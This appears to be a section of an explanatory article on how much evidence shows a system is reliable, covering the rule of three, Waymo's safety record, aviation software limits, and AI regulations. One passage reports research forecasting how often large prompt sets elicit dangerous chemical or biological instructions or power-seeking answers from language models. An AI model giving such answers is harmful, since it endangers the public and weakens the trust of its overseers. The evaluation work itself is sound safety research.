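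A practical remedy for hidden faults is to count every use of the backup as a failure of the main component, even when the user notices nothing. An operator that tracked how many requests its cars sent during small outages could have estimated how many they would send during a large one. It could also rehearse the surge with fault injection, with a simulated fleet sending requests all at once and the real staff answering them. Lurie has asked California to require a broadly similar test, in which companies would demonstrate that their cars can handle large public events.

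Perrow's analysis also suggests designing the system with more slack. A car that pulled over before it asked for help would block less traffic however long the answer took. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park during the blackout, but only after the queue had formed. On July 4, traffic left some cars with nowhere to go, so pulling over works only if the car starts early enough to find a space.

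## How much evidence would show that a system is reliable enough, and what do rules require?

An operator that has added backups and rehearsed a surge must still decide whether the system is reliable enough to use. The most direct evidence is a record of running without failure, and a short formula measures how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

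(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system passes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials, that limit is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

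The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use. The 829 Waymo cars affected by the San Francisco blackout were closer to one trial than to 829 independent ones, because the same event affected them all on one evening.

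### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

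Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit, because researchers need deaths to count. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes by test driving before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit.

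Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and the company adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles about a week later. But Waymo drove most of those miles while already carrying the public, so its record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

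Driving 275 million miles passes the test only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. El Español gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate implies about 182 crashes over the whole distance, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. The figure for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. A count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real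 reduction could be as small as 85% or as large as 99%.

Even 85% would be a large improvement if the comparison with human drivers is fair. Waymo calculates the human rate itself and, according to Clubic, applies a 32% correction because people don't report every minor crash. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made their own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles. They found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. That is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

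### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The requirements for aircraft are far stricter than a standard based on human drivers. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

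Testing many copies at once still takes too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

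Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no previous opinion about a system should expect from it. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system runs for another s hours without one is:

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

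Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. This works for modest reliability targets, but progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended another program's trend to the reliability required for flight and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

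Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so testers can simulate far more operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are right, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They also wrote that the lowest failure rate anyone can support with evidence depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that one fixed limit applies to every system.

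This problem arises when failures are rare but a single one would do great harm. Most AI systems fail far too often for it to apply. For example, a hospital can learn from a few hundred sepsis cases that a model misses 40% of them.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually begin with some opinion of a system's reliability, perhaps from simulation results or from a simple emergency-stop program that engineers have proved correct. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so much detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars meet a design goal, and the method finds the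 least favorable set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

Suppose the goal is a death rate, ε, one hundredth of the human rate, p. In the least favorable case with no deaths in testing, the cars have a 90% chance of only just meeting the goal and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as people are therefore 9 to 1 before testing. After n miles without a death, they become:

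odds after testing = odds before testing × e^((p − ε) × n)

A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. That takes 69 million test miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts at 10% has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

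The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief. In the first case, testing raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and somebody has to justify the initial 90% with evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety programs that engineers can verify, as in the Simplex architecture. But if an unforeseen condition violates the assumptions behind the proof, the initial belief is wrong when the operator needs it most.

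The test record also has to distinguish between types of failure. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that counts both simply as "failures" can make software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. Correct labels can also be as hard to get as they are for purchases that a bank has refused. If the monitor brakes, analysts have to reconstruct in simulation whether a crash would otherwise have followed.

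### Why new conditions and software updates weaken the record

Counting failures, as in OpenAI's replays of real conversations, doesn't depend on a list of conditions, but it covers each condition only as often as that condition occurred.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and one mile in 100,000 has an unusual condition, such as deep snow. The fleet has then driven 2,750 miles in snow. By the rule of three, those miles show only that the death rate in snow is below about one per 900 miles, which is almost no reassurance. If the company expands to a city with snow on a tenth of its roads, the fleet's record provides very little evidence about safety there.

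ConsumerAffairs reports that results differ between cities. The insurance institute's researchers found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, although the sample there was small. A company that predicted results elsewhere from its Phoenix record alone would have been too optimistic.

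Evidence from one place can still be useful in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cars that move to a new area by including a belief that they will do no worse there than in the old one. The miles already driven then reduce the testing needed after the move, but each additional mile reduces it by less. This makes sense because if an assessor is only 80% sure that the new city is no harder, more miles in the old city cannot remove the other 20% of doubt.

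Software updates create a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If Waymo drove 50 million miles a quarter and changed its software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would show only that the version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate in 2013.

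The strict view probably discards too much evidence, because most updates change a small part of the software and are meant to improve it. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from that fault has no upper limit. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared after an intended repair. An operator therefore needs some reason to think that an update did no harm. For example, the operator could search for cases in which the new version fails and the old one does not.

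Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as Strigini pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post. This assumption is harder to meet over a longer record, since a company is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for years.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Language models receive so many requests that even very rare failures will occur. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the rule of three limits the rate to 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 dangerous answers in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer to it, even if none appears during the test.

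A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular answer from the model. A model's answers involve chance, so it may comply once in a million attempts with a prompt it normally refuses. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer from the model's word probabilities, or estimate it by running the prompt many times.

The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompt in a large collection. In extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century, the largest values in many kinds of data follow a predictable pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

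score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts:

worst score among n prompts ≈ c + k × ln n

Here c and k come from the fitted line. This means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds.

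| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds on one attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, though, 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a dangerous answer after a few dozen attempts. Many weak prompts can also add up to a large risk. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, running each of them once has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

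Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that another model wrote to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

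A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more, mostly where the true probability was tiny. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues ran each prompt repeatedly and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

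They also applied the method to 100,000 standing instructions that assigned a model different jobs and personalities, to see whether any would make it choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to these questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

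All the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. The developer must also specify a behavior before measuring its probability, so the method can predict rare instances of a listed failure that ordinary testing would miss, but not a kind of failure that nobody has described. It could complement OpenAI's replays, which cannot measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The largest collection of prompts in the experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the smallest test, while a popular service receives billions of requests.

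### What laws and standards require

None of the main laws and standards sets a minimum number of failure-free miles, hours or requests for every AI system. Most require developers to follow a process and document it. The table compares six documents.

| Document | Legal force | Does it require evidence about unforeseen conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only resilience in general terms |
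| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The same | No, but the monitoring it requires may reveal them |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Yes, but the developer sets the target |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Partly, as support for a safety argument |
| US FDA's 2025 request for comment | None | No |
| NIST AI 800-4 | None | No |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy or specify how to measure resilience. Article 9 requires developers to analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to test against thresholds they set beforehand. A developer could therefore comply without producing any evidence about conditions beyond the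 risks it identified.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This is a process requirement, but it adds to what testing can show, because real use includes conditions the developer did not list. How much the developer learns depends on what it chooses to measure. A plan that tracked only average accuracy would have missed the arrival of COVID-19 in the chest X-rays that Kore and colleagues studied.

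In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Cars fall largely outside these articles because the EU has separate rules for approving vehicles.

**ISO 21448** is an international standard for road vehicles that deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera cannot recognize a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Salako and Muhammad contrast it with ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctioning parts. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Developers are supposed to reduce both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can redesign the car to handle known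 hazards and look for unknown ones through long road trials or randomized simulation.

Of the six documents, ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring evidence about unforeseen conditions, but that evidence has the same limits as any failure count. If a million miles of trials reveal no new hazard, the rule of three puts the rate of new hazards below about three per million miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter could still meet about 150 new hazards each quarter.

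**UL 4600**, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard includes long lists of hazards to consider but no pass-or-fail test of the product. The developer must also track measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. For instance, if the argument assumes that remote staff respond to a car within 30 seconds, the developer should monitor response times. This monitoring could reveal a problem whose cause nobody predicted, but only if the developer has written down the assumption that fails.

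Documenting good practice does not show how reliable the resulting system is. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the practices recommended in software safety standards reduce failures. A safety case at least gives an outside assessor a specific claim to challenge.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked, among other things, which data to collect, how to detect a decline in performance and what should trigger a response. The consultation closed that December. The request imposed no duties and proposed no new policy.

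Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a medical device's AI, together with the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The tests give evidence about each new version, but the plan covers only the changes and tests that the manufacturer chose in advance.

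In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report surveys problems in monitoring deployed AI and sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review to propose categories of monitoring and list gaps, barriers and open questions. It also quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on which monitoring methods to use.
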